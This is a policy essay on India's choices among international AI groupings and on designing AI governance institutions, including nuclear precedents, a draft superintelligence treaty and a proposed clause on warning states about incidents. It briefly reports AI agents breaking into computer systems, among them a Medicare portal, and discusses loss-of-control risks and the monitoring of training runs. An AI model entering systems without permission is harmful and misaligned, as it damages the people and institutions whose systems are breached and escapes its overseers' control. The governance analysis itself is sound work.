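The Emirati supercomputer deal is between two governments and covers one machine. India can also join standing groups of governments that work on AI, some led by the United States or China and others meant to reduce dependence on both. Joining usually requires little of members at first, but partners may later expect India to turn down offers from their rivals.

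| Group | What it asks of India | What it offers | Whether India could enforce the offer | What joining rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica, led by the United States | Help in protecting chips, minerals and sensitive technology | An effort to give "trusted partners" access to AI | No | Nothing in writing, but close technology ties with China may cost India trust |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | Cooperation on developing and governing AI | A seat in a new treaty body | No reported duty to supply anything | Nothing in writing, but Washington may object |
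| BRICS | Agreement on joint statements | A say in texts that China and Russia also accept | No | Nothing |
| G20, with Britain's "Manchester Compact" in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks | A say in a text alongside both the United States and China | Probably not | Depends on the text |
| Middle-power coalitions | Independent testing and shared incident reports | Earlier warnings, comparable test results | No | Nothing in writing |

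### What Pax Silica promises about access

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The initiative grew from seven founding signatories to 25 by August 2026 (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*). India was not in the first group (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*), but it joined on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit.

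Chips are the best reason for India to belong to Pax Silica. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were all members by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, adds Taiwan. Together with the United States, these places design and make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that print them, and India imports every such chip it uses.

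The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text, is much weaker on access to models. In it, governments say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they list "frontier foundation models" among the fields for partnership. This commits them only to try. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, require notice before a cutoff, or name anyone to hear a complaint. It also calls for cooperation in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access", so an American official could cite it to defend a cutoff as easily as an Indian official could cite it to object.

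The order against Anthropic tested this wording 16 weeks after India signed. India lost access to Claude Fable 5, as did Britain and Japan, which had been members from the start. Membership did get India a quick hearing, as it received the spoken assurance in June on the sidelines of a Pax Silica summit. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry also told Seth that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. This was useful to know, but it implied that access to new models would be delayed.

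Five months later, India and the United States had an opportunity to put the assurance in writing. On 15 November, they signed the San Francisco Declaration with eight other members: Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They signed it at a meeting convened by Jacob Helberg, the American official who had discussed access with India in June. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission may follow.

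The new declaration mostly concerns what members should protect. This includes infrastructure such as energy, communications and ports. It also includes sensitive technology, such as software and know-how, that could give a hostile buyer a military or economic advantage, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). The declaration does not grant automatic access to controlled technology, as MakhanaMornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out, or allocate any investment to India. Either India did not ask for the June assurance in writing or the United States would not give it.

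The signatories plan five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. India could use one of them to ask for advance notice of cutoffs. It should not expect much money. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this the government had approved or spent. Even the full amount is less than a quarter of the IndiaAI Mission's original budget, and it would have to serve many countries.

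The working groups may also make requests of India. The San Francisco text does not name China, ban any supplier or impose immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). But a group on technology security could easily ask India to stop Chinese developers from renting chips in its data centres, or object when a ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default". Sridhar Vembu's plan for Indian organisations to use Chinese models would work against that aim.

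A separate statement from June could restrict members' domestic AI policies. Thirty-five countries signed it, committing to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). It is not binding, but a signatory that later drafts a strict AI law can expect American negotiators to bring it up.

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, finds the criteria for joining Pax Silica unclear and the commitments vague. Bean acknowledges similar complaints, including that the group leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it better placed than other groups of its kind. These judgements are compatible for India, because a seat among the chip-making countries is worth having as long as the Indian government does not treat it as a guarantee of supply.

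### China's organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". India, which regularly claims to speak for the Global South, did not join.

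India probably stayed out of WAICO more because of its disputed border with China and Pakistan's place among the founders than because it belongs to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan is in both groups, and its president praised WAICO at the opening ceremony, so membership of Pax Silica did not force India to stay out. India has joined Chinese-led bodies when the benefits were large enough. It is the second-largest shareholder in the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and has borrowed more from it than any other country.

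WAICO has offered nothing comparable so far. Unlike Pax Silica, it rests on a treaty, but its reported aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. A binding duty to cooperate is of little use if nobody can tell when a member has breached it. Open-weight models are the most valuable thing China supplies to Indian users of AI, who can download them whether or not India joins WAICO.

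India could lose more by staying out of WAICO if the organization starts writing technical standards. Indonesia and other members might adopt them, and Indian IT companies selling there would then have to follow rules that India had no part in drafting. India would also have more reason to join if China reserved computing power or new models for members. Until either happens, India loses little by waiting, although it would have had more influence over the first rules as a founding member.

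### BRICS and the Manchester Compact

BRICS gives India a place to discuss AI with China without joining a Chinese organisation. The group began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, South Africa joined soon afterwards, and the members now also include Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. At the 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI. They wanted the UN to lead AI governance, defended each country's right to make its own rules, and called for fair payment to the owners of work used to train AI. India's commerce ministry proposed its compulsory copyright licence five months later.

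India hosted the next summit and so had more influence over the text. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration of 12 September 2026 recognises AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. This wording does not oblige China to share a model or India to regulate one. BRICS leaders work by consensus, and members that disagree about borders, sanctions and the United States can agree on general aims much more easily than on inspections.

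The most practical asset of BRICS is the New Development Bank, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, which hold equal shares in it. The bank could lend for the power lines and data centres that Indian AI needs, but it could not guarantee a supply of the best chips, because those would still need American approval.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). A duty to disclose incidents could help India a great deal, because no other government has to tell it when an AI agent breaks into an Indian system.

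A strong compact is unlikely because the G20 decides by consensus and the American delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright. Another obstacle is that Britain has no general AI law with which to carry out its side. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026), so other governments may ask why they should legislate first.

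The G20's record on tax is also discouraging. Its leaders endorsed the OECD's profit-sharing plan in October 2021, but five years later the United States has not joined the treaty to implement it. An AI compact that relied on American legislation could fail for the same reason.

But India has some advantages in the negotiation. It used its G20 presidency in 2023 to bring in the African Union as a permanent member, which gives Kenya indirect representation. If India proposed wording early, such as a deadline for warning a foreign government about an incident, it would help write an international text instead of only endorsing one. It could not help write the Council of Europe's treaty. A precise duty like this deadline would make even a weak compact worth more to India than an ambitious one without any precise duties.

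### What middle powers might pool

Interest in a coalition of middle powers grew after Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, spoke at Davos in January 2026, according to Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026). The non-profit suggests that such a coalition start with a few achievable goals, such as red lines for certain uses, transparency guidelines and standard incident reports. Similarly, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House called global consensus on AI "a no-go" at the New Delhi summit but thought that small coalitions could agree on particular issues and expand later, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026).

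*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory testing before models are released, the sharing of reports on serious incidents, and work towards an international institution. Norway, Finland, 18 other countries and the European Commission backed it in September. The signatories included Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but India, Brazil and Indonesia were not on the list of 21 September. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text in Paris. The governments included Canada, France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but again not India, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

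The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and sharing information about serious incidents. The wording on incidents is weak, since the signatories only recognise "the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are also absent from the list of signatories.

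Testing is probably the easiest work for countries to share. Suppose checking a model for general dangers costs $2 million and checking its safeguards in one more language costs $100,000. Ten countries that each test alone in one language would spend $21 million in total, but if they shared the general work, they would spend $3 million. India would save a smaller proportion because it has so many languages. Testing in the 22 languages listed in its constitution would cost it $2.4 million, including a $200,000 share of the general work, compared with $4.2 million alone. Even $2.4 million is over ten times what India seems to have for all safe and trusted AI in a year. The countries would also need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

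Pooled computing power could be cheaper because members are busy at different times. If India and Canada each need 100 servers at their own busiest hour and only 30 at the other's, they need 200 servers separately but 130 together. The saving depends on trust, because in an emergency the country hosting the servers could serve its own hospitals first, and nearly all the chips would fall under American export law wherever they were.

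Buying together could give countries the most influence, but it is also the hardest arrangement to sustain. Suppose Canada, India and Sierra Leone jointly ask a developer for early access to its models for testing, which would cost the developer $300 million a year in delays. The developer earns a yearly profit of $250 million in Canada, $200 million in India and $1 million in Sierra Leone. None of them could succeed alone, but together they could put $451 million of profit at risk and should succeed, as long as the developer believed they would all stop buying.

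The developer could then offer Canada a $50 million research centre to drop out. It would lose another $201 million in profit by refusing the other two, but the total of $251 million is still less than the $300 million the delays would cost. To prevent this, members would have to promise not to make separate deals. Neither the September call nor the Paris text contains such a promise, and India would find it awkward to make one while bidding against other countries for data centres.

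Some pooling has already worked on a smaller scale. Wilkinson gave the example of a Singapore-led family of open-weight models adapted for South-East Asian languages. Any member can keep a copy of the models if the partnership ends. India could try the same with Bangladesh for Bengali, or with Sri Lanka and Singapore for Tamil, without first agreeing on how to treat OpenAI.

### Canada, India and Sierra Leone

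Canada, India and Sierra Leone all depend on foreign frontier models, but they would bring very different needs to a coalition.

| | Canada | India | Sierra Leone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income group | High | Lower-middle | Low |
| Developers at home | Cohere, below the frontier | Sarvam, further below | None of comparable size |
| Public money for AI safety | About $7 million a year for its institute | Perhaps $200,000 a year | Very little |
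| What it would most want | Customers for Cohere and less reliance on the United States | Reliable access and chips | Low prices and someone to test models for it |
| On the September 2026 call | Yes | No | No |
| On the Paris Declaration | Yes | No | Yes |
| In Pax Silica by June 2026 | No | Yes | No |

Canada would be a seller as well as a buyer. At the New Delhi summit, the head of AI policy at Cohere, a Canadian company, asked governments to coordinate their purchasing rules so that companies would not have to comply with a different set in each country. That would lower costs for small buyers too, but a joint purchase of Cohere's models would benefit Canada in a way it would not benefit India, which would ask why the coalition wasn't buying from an Indian company, Sarvam. Canada also sends most of its exports to the United States, which limits how far it can go in a dispute with Washington.

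Rajesh Nambiar, the president of the Indian industry body Nasscom, told the same panel that the main barriers for emerging economies were costly computing power, scattered data and unreliable electricity. He favoured shared chips, cloud credits and pilot projects before heavy regulation. The September call puts regulation first, including mandatory testing. That may explain why India didn't sign, but Kenya and South Africa both did, so India's absence isn't typical of poorer countries.

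Sierra Leone has the least bargaining power and may gain the most from cheap models. Only about a third of its people have electricity. Björkegren and colleagues (2025) followed 469 teachers there who had access to an AI chatbot through a messaging app. The teachers used the chatbot more often than web search for help with teaching, and each answer cost 87 percent less than the mobile data needed to load web search results. If a coalition delayed a cheap model for two months of tests, these teachers would have to wait for it, but they would also benefit if the tests found that the model gave wrong answers in Krio.

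These differences make a narrow coalition more practical than a broad one. All three governments would want to hear quickly about a dangerous incident, and none of them loses anything by sharing a warning. They would agree much less easily on which models to buy or how long to test them. India already has a technology partnership with Australia and Canada, announced in November 2025, and could start by sharing incident warnings through it.

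### Belonging to several groups at once

Indian diplomats call their general approach multi-alignment: India works with rival powers on different matters without joining either side. This suits AI fairly well because no partner has everything India needs. The United States has the best closed models and controls the best chips, Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, the United Arab Emirates has money, and Britain has experienced testers. If India dealt with only one of them, it would also have less bargaining power, because the others could stop competing for it.

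Critics reply that a country that commits to no partner gets no firm commitment from any. American officials decide who counts as a trusted partner, and they may hesitate over a government that runs Chinese models and hosts a summit for Russia. In August 2025 President Trump punished India for buying Russian oil by doubling the tariff on Indian goods to 50 percent. He withdrew the increase only in February 2026, the month India joined Pax Silica.

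The Biden administration's chip rule would have favoured closer US allies by capping India's imports but not Britain's or Japan's. Being a closer ally did not protect access to models in June 2026, when British and Japanese users lost it along with Indian users. India could therefore have given up its ties with China and still lost access to the models.

India's conduct in 2026 has been less balanced than the term "multi-alignment" suggests. It joined the American group in February and signed that group's second declaration in November, five months after the cutoff. It declined to join the Chinese group and agreed on a general statement with the other BRICS members. India has mostly accepted offers of investment, chips and development, and it has not signed calls for limits or tests on frontier models, even when other developing countries did.

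This pattern has brought India meetings, investment and a spoken assurance, but no written promise of access or right to be warned. The lack of a right to be warned is easier to fix. OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration less than two months after Australia learned that one of the company's agents had broken into a Medicare portal. Anyone in India will be able to read the test results that the signatories plan to publish, but confidential alerts may go only to participating governments. Endorsing the declaration would commit India to little beyond what its officials already say in speeches, and it could add CERT-In to the list of agencies to be alerted.

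## Designing an international institution to fill the gap

None of the groups India has joined gives it a right to hear about an incident, see a model's test results or keep a service running. Proposals for a new international body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, but the two do very different work. A body for AI could have at least five functions, each needing a different membership and budget.

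| Function | Who must join | What someone must check | Who would pay | What a middle-income member gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning of incidents | Host countries | When a developer knew, and when it sent the warning | Developers, plus members for a small office | Time to repair its systems |
| Joint testing | Enough buyers to interest a developer, or a host country that orders access | That testers examined the model actually on sale | Members, in proportion to income | Tests in its own languages |
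| Limits on training | The United States, China and the chip-making countries | Where chips are and what they run | Mainly host countries | Less risk of catastrophe, but limits on its own models |
| Guaranteed access | The United States, and a country to hold a reserve | Whether a member has really lost its supply | Donors, and members that draw on the reserve | Hospitals and banks that keep working |
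| Sharing of gains | Countries where developers earn or pay tax | Companies' revenue, and how recipients spend the money | Host countries or developers | Money, chips and training |

The United States could start warning other countries about incidents at American companies without any promise from China, because a warning to India gives China no advantage. A limit on training would work only if the United States and China both accepted it and could check each other's compliance. If negotiators put warnings and limits in the same treaty, the warnings would have to wait until the two countries trusted each other's inspectors.

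However, India would lose bargaining power if it negotiated everything separately. Its consent to limits is one of the few things it could trade for access or money, and it can make that trade only if the limits are negotiated together with what it wants in return.

### How older institutions have worked

States declare their uranium and plutonium to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure samples, seal containers and review camera footage to see whether any has gone missing. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s because they checked only what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the agency drew up a stronger protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

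This kind of accounting suits AI chips fairly well, because they are expensive and come from a handful of factories, but it doesn't suit trained models, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more without anything going missing. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came out against global control of AI in July.

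The UN's aviation agency audits governments, not airlines. It checks whether a country has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors, and it publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. Other governments can act on such findings. In January 2014 the American regulator decided that India's oversight was too weak and stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and recovered its rating in April 2015. An AI body could similarly audit American or Chinese regulators, but a bad result would matter only if other countries then refused to buy that country's models. Even then, an American developer could fall back on its home market, whereas an airline needs foreign permission for every international route.

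CERN is a better precedent for joint testing. Its members have shared the cost of its machines since 1954, roughly in proportion to national income. India, an associate member since 2017, pays a reduced contribution and its companies can bid for contracts, but it has no vote on the governing council. A version of CERN that built frontier models would be prohibitively expensive, since CERN's budget is a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year and capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. A shared testing laboratory could be much cheaper. But CERN owns its machines, whereas AI testers would need a developer's permission to examine a closed model.

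The closest precedent for guaranteed access is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to load one large power reactor. Donors, including the American investor Warren Buffett, gave about $150 million to set it up. A state can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for non-commercial reasons and it accepts inspections of all its nuclear activities. India does not accept inspections of its military sites, so it could not use the bank.

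An AI version would hold open-weight models and, more importantly, chips to run them. The farmers' helpline described earlier needed 48 chips. A reserve for a hundred services of that size would need 4,800, which would cost about $62 million a year at the Indian price of 140 rupees per chip per hour. Members could let researchers use the chips until an emergency. The reserve would also need the United States to promise not to disable the chips or block their replacement, since most would be American designs. Russia and China made comparable agreements to let the fuel bank's uranium cross their territory.

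The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for sharing gains. India and China initially refused to join because replacement chemicals would cost them money. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and they set aside $80 million of the first $240 million in case India and China joined, which both did. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. Developing and richer countries each hold seven seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote the other. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

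India had bargaining power in that negotiation because a billion people buying refrigerators could have undone other countries' cuts. It has no comparable power in AI while it is far from training a frontier model. It could gain some as companies build large data centres there, because a limit on training would be much less useful if developers could move to a country that had not signed. India would therefore be more likely to secure a fund by making it a condition of joining a limit than by asking for aid separately.

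### How the nuclear rules excluded India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested one in 1964. India had not tested one by the cutoff, and it refused to accept a permanent limit that did not apply to China.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which India had no seat, to agree on what they would sell and to whom.

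In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to the power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear activities to inspection. Tarapur was among the first affected, and by 1982 India had to turn to France for the fuel. A change in American law had overridden a written agreement between the two governments, and the same could happen to the June assurance about AI even if Indian officials get it in writing.

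The suppliers adopted a similar condition as a group in 1992. By 2008 Indian reactors were running at about half their capacity, mainly for lack of uranium. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia and as a customer for reactors, so it asked the other suppliers for an exception. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. The deal was so divisive in India that the government faced a confidence vote, which it won by 275 to 256. The suppliers granted the waiver on 6 September 2008, 34 years after the test.

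India then bought uranium from several countries, and within about five years its reactors were running at more than 80 percent of capacity, helped by new mines at home. But the waiver did not give India a vote in the group. India applied to join in 2016, and China has blocked the application.

Supporters of these controls can fairly reply that India had used a reactor intended for peaceful use to make a bomb, and that the penalty probably discouraged other countries. An AI regime might exclude India without any such provocation. If the rules barred anyone from training a frontier model after a set date, countries that already had one could keep it, and India would need a powerful sponsor to get an exception. Waslekar and colleagues present India's atomic programme as a model of self-reliance for AI, but exclusion forced much of that self-reliance on India and left its reactors short of fuel.

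### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects AI much more intelligent than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would stop progress towards such AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign it.

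| Rule in the draft | What it would mean for India |
| --- | --- |
| The United States and China form the first Executive Council, each has a veto, and only the council can amend the treaty or add members to itself | India could make suggestions but could not block anything |
| Council members pay for the central organisation | India would pay only its own costs of complying |
| Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Sarvam's 4,096 chips would reach the limit in about a week |
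| American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, on site, any training above 10²² operations | A Chinese official could stop an Indian company from training a Hindi model |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100 chips must move to declared, monitored sites within 120 days | The 48 chips for the farmers' helpline would count |
| Members can normally buy AI chips and other countries normally cannot | India could hardly afford to stay out |
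| A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters | India could not leave and keep its data centres |

This limit on training would work much like the cutoff date of 1 January 1967. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the treaty, even those far above the limit, but newcomers could not train equally capable ones. The treaty's technical staff could exempt activities they considered safe, such as medical technology, and India might win an exemption for language models. But membership would not give India access to anyone else's model, because the owner would still decide who could use it. Scher and colleagues also mention that members could cut non-members off from American and Chinese models entirely.

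India would have little say in enforcement. Any member could request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The two would also watch each other with spies and satellites, while India would depend on what they chose to share. Scher and colleagues say their council is modelled on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, including India, and no member has a veto.

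As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban would otherwise fail to stop a government willing to accept sanctions. An Indian government that objected to foreign inspectors would object even more to such attacks.

The treaty could still be worth joining. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, it would kill Indians along with everyone else, and no Indian law could prevent it. A halt would also keep India from falling further behind and slow the decline in the price of its software work. If they are wrong, Indians would wait decades for medicines and other discoveries that better AI might have produced. The choice depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and many people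 who doubt their forecast would agree.

An Indian negotiator could support the limits and still ask for changes, such as council seats for countries that host many chips, a right for members to buy access to existing models, and inspectors at Indian sites who come from countries other than China. India would need to ask early, because in the path to the treaty that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China first work out how to disclose their data centres and training runs to each other, and other countries then use the same format.

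### Expiry dates, red lines and an Indian council

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a limit on training last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end the agreement. A member could leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

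An expiry date would help a late developer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members made it permanent, including its unequal treatment of states with and without nuclear weapons. Under Finke's plan, India could renegotiate after five years. A short notice period would also make it easier for both India and the United States to leave than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips.

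India would get a vote on the new conditions only if it were a member, but Finke assumes for simplicity that the first signatories are China and the NATO countries, which would put India among the outsiders with some ability to develop AI. Finke's example of a good reason to withdraw is an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up, so the members would have a reason to keep chips away from India, if only to preserve their agreement.

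Bans on particular uses or behaviours, known as red lines, would avoid some of these problems. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent experts, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, as Waslekar and colleagues describe. The organisers' examples of what to ban include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but by early December 2026 governments had reached no wider agreement on red lines.

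A red line has no cut-off date and would not stop an Indian company from training a large model for harmless purposes. But it would give India no chips, money or access to models, and it would apply to India's own government. A line against mass surveillance could restrict Indian police, and one on nuclear command would cover India's arsenal.

Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count chips, but to confirm that no model helps people make biological weapons, they would have to test every capable model, including secret ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 clearly bans these weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic seemed to recognise this problem when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. He proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop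 biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate models and verify what others do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

In the governance part of *India's AI Gambit*, Waslekar and colleagues propose a National AI Council for India rather than an international body. The prime minister would chair it, with members from the IT ministry, the National Security Council, the space agency, defence research and private companies. They expect the council to strengthen India's bargaining power in AI diplomacy. It probably would, because a treaty on chips and inspections would involve several ministries that could otherwise contradict one another. But the council would still need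 to know what to ask for, and the paper offers no draft text.

### A clause on warning other states

A duty to warn other countries would be a modest request, and governments have accepted one before. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, by which time Swedish engineers had detected the radiation. That September, IAEA members adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could affect them. India has been a party since 1988, although it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

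Such duties can work even between enemies. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, including in years when they were fighting. The lists help each side avoid attacking a reactor and reveal little else. A warning about an AI incident could be similarly limited. One possible version reads:

1. Each party shall require developers and operators of AI systems under its jurisdiction to give notice if they have reasonable grounds to believe that one of their systems has entered, changed or taken data from a computer system in another state without permission.
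2. The notice shall reach that state's published contact point within 72 hours of the first internal record of the suspicion.
3. It shall identify the computer system, the time and the method of entry, as far as the sender knows them. It need not describe the AI system.
4. A sender that cannot identify the state shall notify the secretariat, which shall find the right contact point and forward the notice within 24 hours.
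5. The duty covers unreleased AI systems and protects states that are not parties. A notice is not an admission of liability.

Unauthorised entry triggers the clause, whereas California's reporting rule usually wouldn't cover it. India's contact point would be CERT-In. If the clause had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote to it.

A developer that wanted to avoid sending notices would have several ways to do so.

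| Way around the clause | Possible repair | What the repair would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never search the logs, so that nobody suspects anything | Require a search within 30 days of any run with internet access | A break-in that looks like ordinary traffic |
| Discuss the suspicion only by telephone | Start the clock when any employee knows, and protect whistleblowers | Staff who stay loyal or afraid |
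| Run the tests through a subsidiary in a country that has not signed | Cover every company that sells AI in a member country | Companies with no business there |
| Bury a serious case among thousands of trivial notices | Count only successful entries, and put the most serious first | Honest mistakes about which are serious |
| Claim to be working for an intelligence agency | Limit any exemption to work under a written government order | Spying by governments, which none of them will report |

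The clause would not help when a criminal runs an open-weight model, because the criminal would not report the break-in and the model's developer would not know about it. It would also be hard to enforce. The country that received a notice could compare its date with the date of the break-in in the country's own records, and the secretariat could publish each developer's average delay. The host country would have to impose any penalties. A large developer might prefer a fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, to the bad publicity from reporting a break-in.

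Developers have said they want something like this. At the Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for accurate and rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels to governments, while Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident, according to Xinhua. The United States rejected international controls on AI at the same meeting (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)), but a duty to send a warning would not restrict what American companies could build. Congress could impose this duty without a treaty by adding foreign governments to the recipients in one of the bills it is considering. India could offer the wording for Britain's Manchester Compact in 2027 and, until then, include it in its ministries' contracts to buy AI.

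India would take on the same duty. If an Indian company's AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Karachi, the company would have to tell Pakistan within three days. Indian officials might dislike that, but a clause that exempted warnings to enemies would also let an American official decide that some countries did not deserve a warning.

### Building before a crisis or after it

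The history of nuclear governance gives some support to Chatham House's view that lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis. Nuclear supplier countries organised after India's nuclear test, inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was adopted five months after Chernobyl.

But the negotiators of 1986 could use guidelines on reporting accidents that cross borders, which IAEA experts had published in January 1985. The ozone treaties developed in a similar order. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months later, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Finke draws on this precedent but points out that AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins,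 and so wants limits in place while governments work out the details.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company, which tested the theory that a crisis leads to international rules. The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the attack. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI, and that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Company leaders then asked the Security Council for stronger cooperation, but the United States still refused international controls, so either this crisis was too small to produce rules or a crisis alone is not enough to produce them.

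Chatham House itself argues that governments increasingly disagree about what counts as evidence and who can judge it, which points to the second explanation. In 1986 anyone with a radiation detector could confirm that something had happened. If a power grid failed in 2028, one government might blame an AI agent, another a foreign army and the developer a faulty switch. Without shared logs, agreed tests and inspectors whom several countries trust, the crisis might lead to accusations rather than a treaty.

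The case for building first therefore rests mainly on verification. *AI needs trust*, an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Australia should develop ways to check compliance with an agreement now, because it has no frontier developer. Inspectors from the United States or China might favour their own companies or steal a rival's methods, and Australia has less reason to do either. Early research suggests that a data centre's pattern of electricity use can help show whether it is training a model. The article acknowledges that China does not see Australia as fully neutral because of its alliance with the United States.

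The article's precedent is the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India blocked the text in negotiations that required consensus, objecting that it set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. India still has not signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force until it does. The treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories already operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments can evidently build verification systems before a treaty is in force, and even before they agree on one.

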